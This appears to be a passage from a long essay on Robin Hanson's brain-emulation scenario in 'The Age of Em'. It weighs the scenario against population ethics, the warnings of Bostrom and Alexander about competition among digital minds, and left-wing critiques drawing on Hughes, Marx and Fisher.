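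The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For any large population of people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people find this very hard to accept and take it as a reason to reject the total view. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* explains that Parfit's point also strengthens an older objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to feed everyone to it. It is hard to imagine a single creature with a life millions of times better than the best human life, but not a population millions of times larger, which cheap copying could produce.

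The obvious alternatives lead to very different conclusions about ems. One ranks worlds by average welfare. Another sets a critical level, here 5, and counts only how far each life is above or below it.

| World | Total | Average | Total relative to a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 80 | 0.8 trillion | 80 | 0.75 trillion |
| The same humans plus 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 | −2.25 trillion |
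| The same humans plus 1 trillion ems at 40 | 40.8 trillion | 40.4 | 35.75 trillion |

If em lives are at 2, only the total view favors creating them, but if they are at 40, the critical-level view does too, by a wide margin. So the repugnant conclusion is a serious problem for Hanson only if em lives are barely worth living, and he doesn't think they are. An em could earn only subsistence pay and still have a life well worth living.

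The average view counts against ems even at 40, but it also implies that adding people with good lives makes the world worse whenever those lives are below the current average. Judging a future by its proportion of happy people instead doesn't obviously work better. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* asks whether happy regions should create ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life. That would raise the proportion of happy people, on a loose definition of "happy", but it doesn't seem like progress.

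Parfit also showed that the repugnant conclusion is difficult to avoid. If a trillion people at 2, who harm nobody and are glad to exist, joined the ten billion humans at 80, it would be hard to say that the world had become worse. If everyone had a life at 3 instead, the total would rise from 2.8 to 3.03 trillion, the average would rise too, and the inequality would disappear, so this looks better than the unequal world. Together, these judgments imply that a world of over a trillion people at 3 is no worse than one of ten billion at 80, which is close to what most people wanted to deny.

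Hanson's baseline scenario resembles the middle step of this argument, because rich humans remain and a huge number of poorer ems exist alongside them. Most people find that step easier to accept than the last one. But Parfit's added people do not interact with the original population, whereas humans in the em era live on returns from an economy in which ems do the work. Someone could accept Parfit's step and still object to that arrangement as unjust.

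### Two, five and 4.9

Caplan wanted to know what Hanson's values implied about human extinction, and asked him to rate some futures from 0 to 10. Hanson understood him to be asking about the value of the entire future. He gave these answers:

- 2 if humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct
- 5 if civilization reaches the em stage
- 4.9 if it reaches the em stage and biological humans die out a year later

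Hanson's stated reason for the 5 is that reaching the em stage gives a decent chance of continuing further, rather than the quality of em life itself. The em era is brief, so most of the value may lie in what comes afterwards.

The small gap between 5 and 4.9 alarmed Caplan. He wrote that he had expected and feared this answer, and that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, no matter how many ems there were. He was not worried that robots would actually wipe out humanity, but he was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch them kill everyone he knew. He could not see why Hanson felt no need to reconcile this "near-horror" with his "far-optimism".

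Those terms come from a psychological theory that Hanson himself promotes. He told Fitch that people think about distant things abstractly, which makes them more prone to wishful thinking, and that they think more carefully about concrete details. By that standard, the horror deserves some weight. Caplan's point is a good one, but horror at the death of people one knows is still a poor guide to the value of a whole future.

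Hanson replied in the comments that 0.1 is "a HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, as he thinks it is. If the whole scale represents 100 trillion good lives, 0.1 represents a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. This answers the charge of indifference but doesn't change the order of the ratings. The em stage followed by certain human extinction still rates 2.9 points above a natural human lifespan without AI, because losing all biological humans cancels only a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em stage.

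Parfit used similar reasoning when he argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, mainly because it would also prevent all later generations. Hanson seems to agree, but he counts ems and their successors as later generations. If they survive, most of the loss that makes extinction so terrible on this view does not occur.

In the same comments, Hanson told Caplan that his horror made sense only to people who believe that moral value requires atoms with eight protons in the nucleus. He called this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". Caplan does doubt that ems would be conscious, and if he is right, the ratings no longer hold. But someone who accepts that ems are conscious could still object to the 4.9 rating. Billions of people would have died, presumably against their will. On many moral views that is a wrong which the happiness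 of others cannot make up for, but on the total view those deaths can count only as lost welfare.

### Against waiting to decide

Some longtermist philosophers want humanity to postpone steps of this size. They propose a "long reflection", a period, after the main threats to survival have passed, in which people work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Suggested lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad".

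His main objection is that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices tend to point the same way, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics requires. People would get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

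One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum attributed the disagreement to values, writing that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by anything like present human values and that the em world would contain very little of what people care about. Hanson answered that the em age "overall contains a great deal that I value", probably more than the world does today. He also wrote that he considers an unconstrained age of em better than an eternal long reflection.

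Another participant then suggested a full ranking on his behalf, from worst to best:

1. extinction
2. an eternal long reflection
3. an unconstrained age of em
4. a century of reflection followed by a constrained age of em
5. a constrained age of em with no reflection

Hanson did not adopt it, replying that he had no great confidence that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve the em age or later ones. When the participant asked whether he would agree if the reflection did reduce bad outcomes, he said only that it would need to increase good outcomes as well.

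So Hanson clearly preferred this future only to a reflection that never ends. Proponents of a long reflection don't want an endless one either, since they intend to act on its conclusions. They could share Hanson's preference and still think that a pause of a century, if it could be kept to a century, would be better than both. They and Hanson disagree mostly about whether a pause would ever end and whether anything good would come of it.

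### Can ems vouch for their own lives?

Hanson's utilitarian count relies on creatures finding their own lives worth living. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to poor options, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Contentment of that kind is doubtful evidence that a life is good. The problem is worse for ems, because the economy also selects which ems exist to be asked whether their lives are worth living.

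Suppose that, besides the two contract lawyers who wanted 150 and 120 a month for a copy, there is an equally good third who would accept 105. Once the wage has fallen to 110, only the third lawyer keeps making copies. A later survey of lawyers finds almost all of them saying that life is worth living, since they earn 5 a month more than the least they would accept. Life on 110 is no better than it was, but the people who would have turned it down are missing from the sample. Hanson's argument about copying therefore predicts satisfied ems almost regardless of what their lives are like, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that those lives are good. The right to suicide doesn't solve this, because those who use it are missing from the survey too.

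Selection differs somewhat from adaptation, however, and the difference helps Hanson's case. A woman who loved contract law before anyone scanned her brain has not talked herself into loving it, and her copies' enjoyment is as genuine as hers was. Some people love their work and would happily do more of it, and the em economy may need only about a thousand of them.

But Hanson expects adaptation in the ordinary sense as well. In a 2010 blog post, reprinted in the collection *Our Past*, he suggests that farmers' habits of stoicism and self-sacrifice could be useful for "creating acceptance of em-efficient lifestyles". Religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version of them arrives, and low incomes might make it easier to enforce norms through fear. He told Fitch that humans had already domesticated themselves, becoming more docile under farming and still more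 so in large modern organizations, and that the trend would plausibly continue. An em who accepted deletion for these reasons would have a preference that exists because it suits the economy.

There is also a gap between wanting a life and enjoying it. In *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, Caplan quotes Hanson's summary of research finding that people expect to choose money over sleep, friends and shorter commutes, even though they expect to be less happy as a result. Caplan thought Hanson's post on the subject was completely wrong, but the gap matters here whoever was right. Ems who want to go on and who work well get copied more. Happiness helps an em get copied only as far as it makes the em want to go on or work well.

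Hanson's best reply is that if upbringing and selection discredit what ems think of their lives, they also cast doubt on what present-day readers think of ems. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he notes that foragers who lived near farmers often despised their way of life, and that farmers often despised industry. He compares readers who reject ems to parents thinking of disowning a child, and says such parents should first study the child's life and ask whether the value at stake is really a core one. People now accept far more ranking and order-giving at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week.

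That is a good reason to distrust immediate disgust. But if every era trains people to approve of it, then people's approval, including the ems', can't settle how good their era is. The argument has to rely on facts that don't depend on approval: whether ems are in pain, have friends, can refuse to make a copy or leave a job, and are free from coercion. Hanson's scenario is reassuring about pain and friendship but much less definite about freedom. He doesn't claim that his plea should win everyone over, and he tells readers who study em life closely and still want to disown it, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

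His case is most convincing for the first ems, whose tastes formed in ordinary human lives before anyone could profit from copying them. It weakens as selection continues, and Alexander fears that selection would continue until ems had lost most of what made their lives worth counting.

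## The case for it as a warning: Bostrom and Alexander

Bostrom and Alexander accept most of Hanson's economics, but they worry that the pressures that create the em economy would continue after it arrived. Ems who fall in love, take vacations and swear might be only an early stage. Competition might later eliminate love and vacations, and eventually anyone capable of enjoying them. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims and disagrees mostly about how likely the scenario is and how much such a civilization would be worth.

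### What competition might remove

Bostrom made the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), twelve years before Hanson's book came out, but he was already drawing on Hanson's work. He cites Hanson's 1994 essay for the economics of uploads and a 1998 paper on the race to settle space, and he thanks Hanson for comments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's chapter on worlds with many competing powers starts from Hanson's model of low regulation, secure property rights and cheap digital minds. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose this model because it is the easiest to analyze with standard economics, not because he thinks it is the most likely or best outcome.

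Like Hanson, Bostrom expects copying to push average income down to subsistence unless something limits the copying. Settling space would not help for long, because copies can multiply exponentially, while even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially. He then asks what kinds of mind would be left after long competition at subsistence income, and describes two bad possibilities.

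In the milder scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the survivors are conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humor, love, games, art and friendship disappear because they aren't profitable.

Bostrom accepts that these things were useful, since they survived a very long period of human evolution. Many of them may have begun as signals that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it. But he thinks uploads would have less use for such signals. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. An upload that wants to prove its abilities could let an auditor inspect it, much as lenders now check applicants' bank statements. If such display did survive, it might not take a form worth having. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed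 by publicly destroying their own wealth.

In Bostrom's other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", consciousness disappears as well. Neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so minds come under pressure to standardize. An upload has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one. Later it rents eloquence too, and finally it hands decisions about its own life to a module that can read its goals and pursue them more effectively. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

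An economy made up only of very large assemblies and very small modules might be extremely intelligent and yet contain no being whose welfare matters. Most people don't believe that a corporation feels anything beyond what its employees feel, or that a piece of software feels anything at all. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares such an economy to a Disneyland with no children, and Alexander took the title of his 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, from this image. Bostrom allows that modules might work well only when they have developed together, in which case minds of a roughly human kind would survive, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

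Bostrom points out that minds that still enjoy themselves could lose out in two ways. They might go extinct, or they might survive while their share of the world shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one clan in Hanson's economy doubles its wealth every month. Another clan starts out equally rich but spends a tenth of each month's gain on music and vacations, so its wealth grows by 90 percent a month. After two years, about as long as Hanson expects the whole era to last, the second clan has fallen from half of their combined wealth to 23 percent, but it is almost five million times richer than when it started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if it continued, because the hardworking clan uses up resources that could have supported better lives. For clans that live on property, though, the disaster is slow by the standards of that economy. A clan that lives on wages is in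 more immediate danger, because employers can hire someone else if its leisure makes its labor a tenth more expensive.

### Which mood pays best

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether emulated workers would enjoy their work. He thinks imagining how a person would feel in their circumstances largely misses the point, because digital equivalents of drugs or surgery could easily alter an emulation's mood. The owners of capital would therefore choose whichever mood earned them the most.

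People in worldwide surveys rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which offers some encouragement. But cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled health and good standing to other hunter-gatherers, and an employer who can inspect a worker's record doesn't need that signal. Bostrom suggests that the most productive worker in most jobs might be sullen or anxious, concentrating on not making mistakes. He imagines a runner at full effort on a steep treadmill, whose next break will come at death, 49 years away. He thinks one could equally argue that joyful eagerness works best, in which case the em economy could be "quite paradisiacal", and he doesn't claim to know which is right.

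This further weakens Hanson's inference from the happiness of productive people today, because happiness and productivity might be linked only while nobody can adjust them separately.

### A singleton as the remedy

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent these outcomes. The first is to stop joyless minds from arising. Careful checking could make copying errors extremely rare, but minds also change as they learn, grow and improve themselves, and preventing that might require a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to do it. Hanson's argument about wages also depends on such people.

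The second is to change what pays. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that still enjoy things, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most valuable. Bostrom asks why the market couldn't manage this by itself, since people who value play can pay for it, and gives three reasons for doubt:

- more efficient minds might rob the others, or get governments to favor them
- people's tastes might drift over very long periods
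- everyone might leave it to somebody else to pay for the survival of minds worth having

A country that taxes its most productive minds will fall behind countries that don't, so selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can survive without being as productive as possible.

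Bayesian Investor's *ems evolve* (2017) agrees that the danger depends on decentralized control. The post argues that Hanson's em era looks too unstable to last, but that worries about how ems would evolve don't require it to last, only some doubt about whether a central government could enforce its rules. The post adds that even a single all-powerful AI would have to resolve the tension between evolution and the values people want to keep.

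Bostrom admits that a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, including permanent worldwide oppression. Hanson raised much the same objection to the long reflection, so the two disagree mainly about which danger is worse. In a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson calls his scenario a "no-action baseline" that can help people work out how to change the outcome. A reader can therefore accept the scenario as a forecast and still treat it as a warning.

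### From a battery company to an economy without people

In his *Book Review*, Alexander starts by imagining an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people connected with it want other things. The inventor believes in technology, the workers are supporting their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. A mother who buys one of the cars wants to take her child to soccer practice.

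First, the firm replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that optimizes battery design, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each change raises profits, and only the shareholders and customers still want anything else. Then banks that lend to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between firms. Finally, the whole economy works this way, with automated banks lending to automated companies that sell to other automated companies. It keeps growing, with new mines and factories and perhaps expansion to other worlds, but nobody benefits.

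Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and places Hanson's scenario on a spectrum that leads to it. The spectrum runs from today's economy to ems who have leisure, ems who have none, ems with minds altered to suit their work, and finally machines that trade only with other machines.

Alexander takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, but warns that he may have misread Land. On Alexander's reading, Land sees the economy acquiring a kind of agency, until growth becomes the whole purpose of civilization. Alexander says that Land does not regard this as a dystopia and seems to confuse a maximally efficient economy with God. Land's own attitude is less clear. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê told him that asking whether somebody is "for" such a process misses the point, and Land agreed. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports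 that Land expects digital superintelligence to kill everyone, and that followers in San Francisco talk of bringing it on as fast as possible. Hanson's position is different because he values lives worth living, and by that standard an economy with nobody in it is worth nothing.

The last step on the spectrum is the weakest, as Alexander more or less concedes in a follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex. Companies have to sell to people, or to companies that sell to people, and so on, so even a long chain should end with human customers and shareholders. He thinks this could fail only by accident. A steel company that wants only mining robots might pair up with a robot maker that wants only steel, and the two might expand forever without other customers. Or each company in a chain of a hundred might serve the next one slightly wrongly, until the last serves nobody. He doesn't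 expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Drugs without side effects

The middle of the spectrum is more worrying because it requires only changes to the workers. Hanson's scenario already includes some. He suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desire with a castration-like tweak, perhaps one they could switch on and off. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can do this now, and he expects ems to adopt the tweak almost as soon as the new era begins.

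He expects tweaks to be much stronger than today's drugs. They could act on one small region of the brain, and there would be no body to harm. Research would also be faster, because an experimenter could run a controlled trial on thousands of copies of one person and restore any damaged copy from a backup.

Alexander worries most about two tweaks. One would work like a stimulant such as Adderall. If addiction and side effects no longer mattered, employers could keep every worker on an improved version all the time, and workers would be unable to let their minds drift. The other is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward center. Ems who controlled their own stimulation could feel content whatever they were doing, so their amount of leisure would hardly matter. Alexander thinks their condition would be worse than slavery if their bosses controlled it instead. With both tweaks,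 a worker might never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task. Most people would refuse, but that would give little protection because employers could copy the few who accepted. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such workers and machines.

These workers might be perfectly happy, and Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who enjoy working eighteen hours a day. He objects that the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose people are contented, drugged and conditioned, also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Readers recoil from that society because they value more than material security. Alexander accepts that his values may be as provincial as his ancestors' were and wants to defend them anyway.

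The comparison to *Brave New World* is good, but it doesn't support Bostrom's remedy, a singleton. A single world state runs Huxley's society and keeps it from changing, so people can lose what they care about under a singleton as well as under competition. Bostrom himself cites the novel when he rejects a static society as a way of preventing joyless minds.

Alexander ends less bleakly than he begins. He says the far end of the spectrum might be morally neutral if the workers there have no conscious thoughts or are permanently content, and that humans might live comfortably nearby on their investments. If he is right, the worst stage comes earlier, while workers are still conscious and somebody else controls how they feel.

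### Hanson's reply, and what each step requires

Hanson thinks Alexander underestimates how useful the human mind is. Its parts survived because they helped people compete, so employers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to discard most of them. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who build relationships at work often do better than those who concentrate on their immediate tasks, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the kind of person an em economy would copy nearly unchanged.

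In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson responds to the fear that ems would have no leisure by pointing to the research on productive breaks and vacations that his book cites. According to the book, fatigue reduces mental performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and rest restores it by 1 percent a minute, so breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the workday. But this schedule is best for a worker who has to keep working afterwards. Alexander points out that a hospital could delete a tired surgeon after an operation and start a rested copy for the next one. In another of his examples, one em takes a vacation every day, and each morning a thousand new copies of it start work, continue for 24 hours and then cease to exist. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, although 99.9 percent of the ems are working at any moment.

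Cheap copying and competition are enough to bring this about without anyone altering a mind. Hanson himself expects most ems at any moment to be spurs, so he and Alexander hardly disagree about the facts at this step. The open question is whether a worker who remembers a vacation but will never have another has lost anything.

Selecting unusually obedient people doesn't require redesigned minds either. Caplan asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of humble workaholics with little personal life. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson calls extreme submission implausible. He expects ems to be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but similar enough that comparisons with humans are still useful. He also argues that threats of pain help only with routine physical labor, and that today's most productive people work for other reasons. This is convincing for jobs that need creativity or initiative,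 but less so for dull jobs, and an economy of trillions of ems would presumably have many of those.

Stimulants and reward control require changes to the mind, but not much understanding of it, since cruder versions exist today. Whether bosses could control the rewards depends more on law than on neuroscience. Hanson's point about useful traits applies to such changes, since a worker who can't daydream may miss things, but a spur with an hour to live has little use for office alliances or long-term ideas. A commenter under Hanson's reply to Alexander adds that the improvements need not be large. An em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing could take over a whole industry, so whoever found the tweak could earn a fortune, and many people would look for others.

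Outsourcing and the loss of consciousness, by contrast, require engineers who can take minds apart and rebuild them. In his 2014 post, Alexander says the decay follows from harsh Malthusian competition *combined with* the ability to edit minds. Without that ability, competition can only select among human minds, and if the first ems are conscious, faithful copies of them will be conscious too. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, which rules out major redesign.

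The argument over the worst outcomes therefore depends heavily on how long that assumption holds. Hanson defends it only for the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances. But at em speeds, even a short era would allow a great deal of research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects millions or more copies of the best scientists to work on improving emulations, because one improvement could benefit every worker at once. He concludes that human-like emulations would be a brief interlude before a very different kind of AI. Brains may well still be mysterious when the first em starts work, but they seem much less likely to remain so after a thousand years of research by people who could copy, pause and dissect their subjects at will.

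Hanson could accept this, since he says little about what follows the em era. But he rated a future that reaches the em stage so highly because it might go further, and Bostrom and Alexander doubt that what comes next would be worth having.

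## The left critique: a market order presented as a law of nature

Bostrom and Alexander fear where competition among ems would lead, but they accept competition as the starting point. Critics on the left ask who set up that competition. An em economy needs laws that let somebody own the hardware, lend money against a copy's future wages, collect the debt and switch off a worker who can't pay the rent. People write such laws, and have written very different ones at other times. Naturalizing a market means describing it as if nobody had made it, so that its results seem inevitable.

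The strongest form of the critique is that Hanson derives low wages from ownership, credit and unrestricted copying, then describes those wages as a return to the condition of animals and of nearly all humans in history. Readers who accept that description may stop asking who owns the computers. They may also come to see poverty that depends on contracts as biological, and think it futile to change the contracts.

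The left has written little about Hanson's scenario itself. The fullest example is a debate from 2006, ten years before his book came out. Much of the left's later writing on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future concerns longtermism or transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and several of the main texts never mention Hanson. The theory that best fits the scenario comes from Karl Marx and the British critic Mark Fisher, who were both writing about other things.

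### Hughes and the missing laws

James Hughes is a bioethicist and transhumanist. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, names him as the most notable figure on the movement's left. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and answered it on a mailing list. In 2007, a journal that Hughes edited published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

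Hughes objected mainly to what Hanson had left out. He asked how selection for people willing to work for very little differed from "a radical Social Darwinism" that would weed out any uploads who wanted unions or a minimum wage. He suggested laws to prevent this, including a fifty-hour limit on the work week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule reserving 30 percent of each upload's computing time for its own unpaid pursuits. He would also limit copying, because he thinks only people who already exist have rights.

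His best argument is that once the law made parents send their children to school, children stopped being cheap labor and became a luxury, so parents had less economic reason to have them. In that case a law changed the supply of people, and the number of uploads would likewise depend on what the law let their makers do with them.

Hanson replied that he had been making a forecast and that Hughes had mistaken his silence for hostility. He denied being a libertarian and said he had written little about regulation because the subject was messy and he felt uncertain. But he did not concede the point about wages. He argued that only population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" could keep uploads' wages well above the cost of making them, and he called this one of the "hard facts" of the scenario.

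Hanson used an example to argue that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An upload who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees can pay them $1 million a year, or he can run 10,000 copies of himself on hidden computers for $10,000. The copies won't report him. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulators raising wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. To enforce the law, they might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to opt out, so there would have to be global governance. Hughes agreed with him on this point.

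This agreement helps Hughes more than it helps Hanson. If a world government could keep wages up, then low wages are a "hard fact" only because such a government is unlikely. Hanson may well be right that it is unlikely, and the hidden computers are a serious problem for any wage law. But this is a political forecast, and readers can dispute it like any other.

Hanson's reluctance to interfere with wages depends partly on his moral views, though his prediction about wages doesn't. He told Hughes that it was good to create beings with lives worth living, and that the repugnant conclusion had "never seemed repugnant" to him. He therefore thought that if a wage law prevented uploads from existing, that must count against the law, though perhaps not decisively. Anyone who agrees with Hughes that possible people have no claim to exist would not count this against the law.

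Hughes was less convincing on who should receive help. Hanson pointed out that people in this world could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight classes. A clan with a million members on subsistence pay could count as a million poor people or as one extremely rich family. Hughes first said money should go from rich to poor, whoever they were. He later admitted that the clans were "a really serious problem" and suggested a legislature with one house for personalities and another for bodies.

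Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the future, attacked a draft of the book on other grounds, though not explicitly from the left. Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, objected to private courts and policing, to faster ems having proportionally more votes, and to the suggestion that ems who couldn't pay their storage fees might be deleted or restored from an old backup. He compared the last of these to shooting tenants who fall behind on the rent, and called the whole approach laissez-faire ideology masquerading as impartial social science. Danaylov seems to treat what Hanson calls predictions as recommendations. But the comparison to tenants is a good one, because missing a payment ends an em's life only if the law lets the hardware's owner switch a person off, and nothing about brain emulation requires such a law.

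### "Adaptive and poor"

The charge that Hanson presents a market order as natural rests on how he tells the story as well as on what he assumes. In his chapter summaries, he compares the foraging, farming, industrial and em eras mainly by group size and growth rate, and doesn't distinguish them by who owned the land or the machines. His industrial era therefore includes Victorian Manchester, the Soviet Union and modern Sweden, and capitalism never appears as a system that began at some point and might end.

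Marxists divide history differently, according to who controls land, tools and labor. *Lifted AF* (Wark, 2026), an essay on a recent theory of software and capitalism, describes how landlords enclosed common land, cancelled peasants' traditional rights and replaced payments in kind with cash rents. Wark considers this a precondition for capitalism, but it wouldn't show up on a chart of doubling times covering two million years.

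Hanson can reasonably answer that he wants to explain enormous changes in growth, and that the differences between capitalist and socialist industry were small by comparison. But he also uses the same sequence to predict wages, working hours and attitudes to authority, all of which ownership and law have greatly affected.

The summaries include the sentence "future individuals must return to being adaptive and poor". The word "must" is stronger than Hanson's full argument, because he allows that a government could prevent this. "Return" implies that poverty is the normal state and prosperity a temporary departure from it, as does his term "dreamtime" for the present.

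The word "adaptive" does the most to make a legal order look natural. Ems would have to adapt mainly to lenders and employers, rather than to drought, disease and one another as foragers did. There would still be selection among ems, but people would choose some of the traits it favored through the laws they made. Under an enforced fifty-hour limit on the work week, for example, an em eager to work eighty hours would have no advantage over one who wanted to stop at fifty.

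The science fiction writer David Brin, invited to comment on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, showed how easily a defense of the scenario can turn into talk of nature. Brin said that Hanson had simply extended to computers what had already happened in nearly all of biology, and that plankton and smelt would not appreciate anyone forcing birth control on them. But this comparison leaves out borrowing and repossession, which have no counterpart in how smelt reproduce. Brin also said that the digital world would be ours to design, within limits, which is much closer to Hughes's argument.

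Hanson usually gives simplicity and realism as his reasons for starting from low regulation. When another participant in the debate argued that nobody could regulate uploads against their will, he called this "another good reason". Simplicity is a reason to start with such a model, but the other two are claims about politics and need their own evidence.

Hanson's lightly regulated economy also contains a good deal of government, which he expects to be better at protecting owners than at limiting what they can do. In the summaries, he suggests that surveillance and tiny identification tags could protect property better than people can now, and that police spurs could search private information and report only the crimes they find. Yet he says that the surveillance needed to restrict copying would be hard to manage. There is some justification for this difference, since a city gains by protecting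 property within its own borders but loses business by restricting copying unless other cities do the same. Ems would benefit from the policing too, because they fear that thieves might copy them and enslave or torture the copies.

### Easier to imagine the end of the world

Fisher uses the term "capitalist realism" for the widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that nobody can even imagine a coherent alternative. His book *Capitalist Realism* opens with the remark that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Neville, in *Real And Unconstrained Utopias*, traces the thought to the critic Fredric Jameson.

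Much of *The Age of Em* fits this description well. Hanson imagines tiny workers who experience a year as a thousand years, and for whom the end of a spur, a copy made for a short task, is like forgetting an afternoon. Yet their economy still has wages, rent, loans and hostile takeovers.

Hanson does expect institutions to change. According to the chapter summaries, ems might sell votes and citizenship, replace zoning with auctions, and rely more on blackmail and less on prison to enforce the law. Cities might commit themselves to the policies that betting markets predict will be most profitable. Most of these ideas extend buying and selling to matters that people now settle in other ways, though Hanson also suggests random juries of voters. Prediction markets, which he has promoted since 1988, appear repeatedly. He argues that competition would favor efficient institutions, and perhaps it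 would. But he already liked many of the institutions he expects to win, so his preferences may have shaped his predictions.

The clans are the main counterevidence. Their members pool finances, shop and bargain as a unit, and avoid competing with one another. Most of what a socialist might want from an economy exists inside a clan, although the clan still has to sell its members' labor to survive. Hanson also thinks that strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans. So he can imagine people living without markets among themselves, but he mostly expects them to do so within groups that compete in a market.

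### Marx against Malthus

Malthus thought that higher wages lead to more children and then to lower wages. Marx rejected this in chapter 25 of the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He held that every mode of production (a historical way of organizing ownership and work) has its own law of population, which applies only under that mode. He thought an abstract law of population existed only for plants and animals, and only where humans had not interfered with them.

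Marx's law of population for capitalism starts with competing firms, which spend a growing share of their capital on machinery and materials and a shrinking share on wages. If a firm's capital doubles from 100 to 200 while the share spent on wages falls from half to a fifth, it pays out 40 in wages instead of 50 and needs fewer workers. The workers it dismisses are surplus to what firms need, even if there is plenty of food for them. Marx called such people a relative surplus population, or an industrial reserve army, and thought that competition from them held down the wages of everyone still in work.

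One of Marx's examples was Ireland, where famine and emigration reduced the population from over eight million in 1841 to about five and a half million in 1866. Malthus's theory implied that the survivors should have been better off. Marx argued that they were as poor as before, because landowners had merged small farms and turned cropland into pasture, which needs fewer workers. Economic historians have since found that Irish real wages rose considerably in the decades after the famine, so the case supports Marx less well than he thought.

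Hanson's displaced humans fit Marx's account closely. Output is enormous, and most humans can't find paid work because investors have cheaper workers. The publisher's description of *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist book on AI by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, warns that AI will either make humanity obsolete or turn it into transhumans "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe". It adds that only a communist revolution could prevent this. Hanson would presumably disagree about the revolution, but his picture of a future without one is fairly similar.

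The ems themselves fit neither theory neatly. Malthus's workers are born whether or not anyone wants to hire them, and Marx's reserve army consists of people whom capital can do without. An em usually exists because somebody expected its work to cover its costs, and copying stops when another em would no longer pay. This looks very much like a law of population peculiar to one economic system, as Marx said there would be. (Whether he would have counted ems as workers or as machinery is a separate problem.)

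Marx also understood subsistence differently from Hanson. He argued that the value of a worker's labor power included a "historical and moral element", the standard of living workers in a given country had come to expect. An English worker's subsistence might include beer and a Sunday off. In Hanson's scenario, lenders and employers favor whoever expects least, so selection gradually removes this element from the wage. Hanson describes this as adaptation, but Marx would have seen it as a defeat for the workers.

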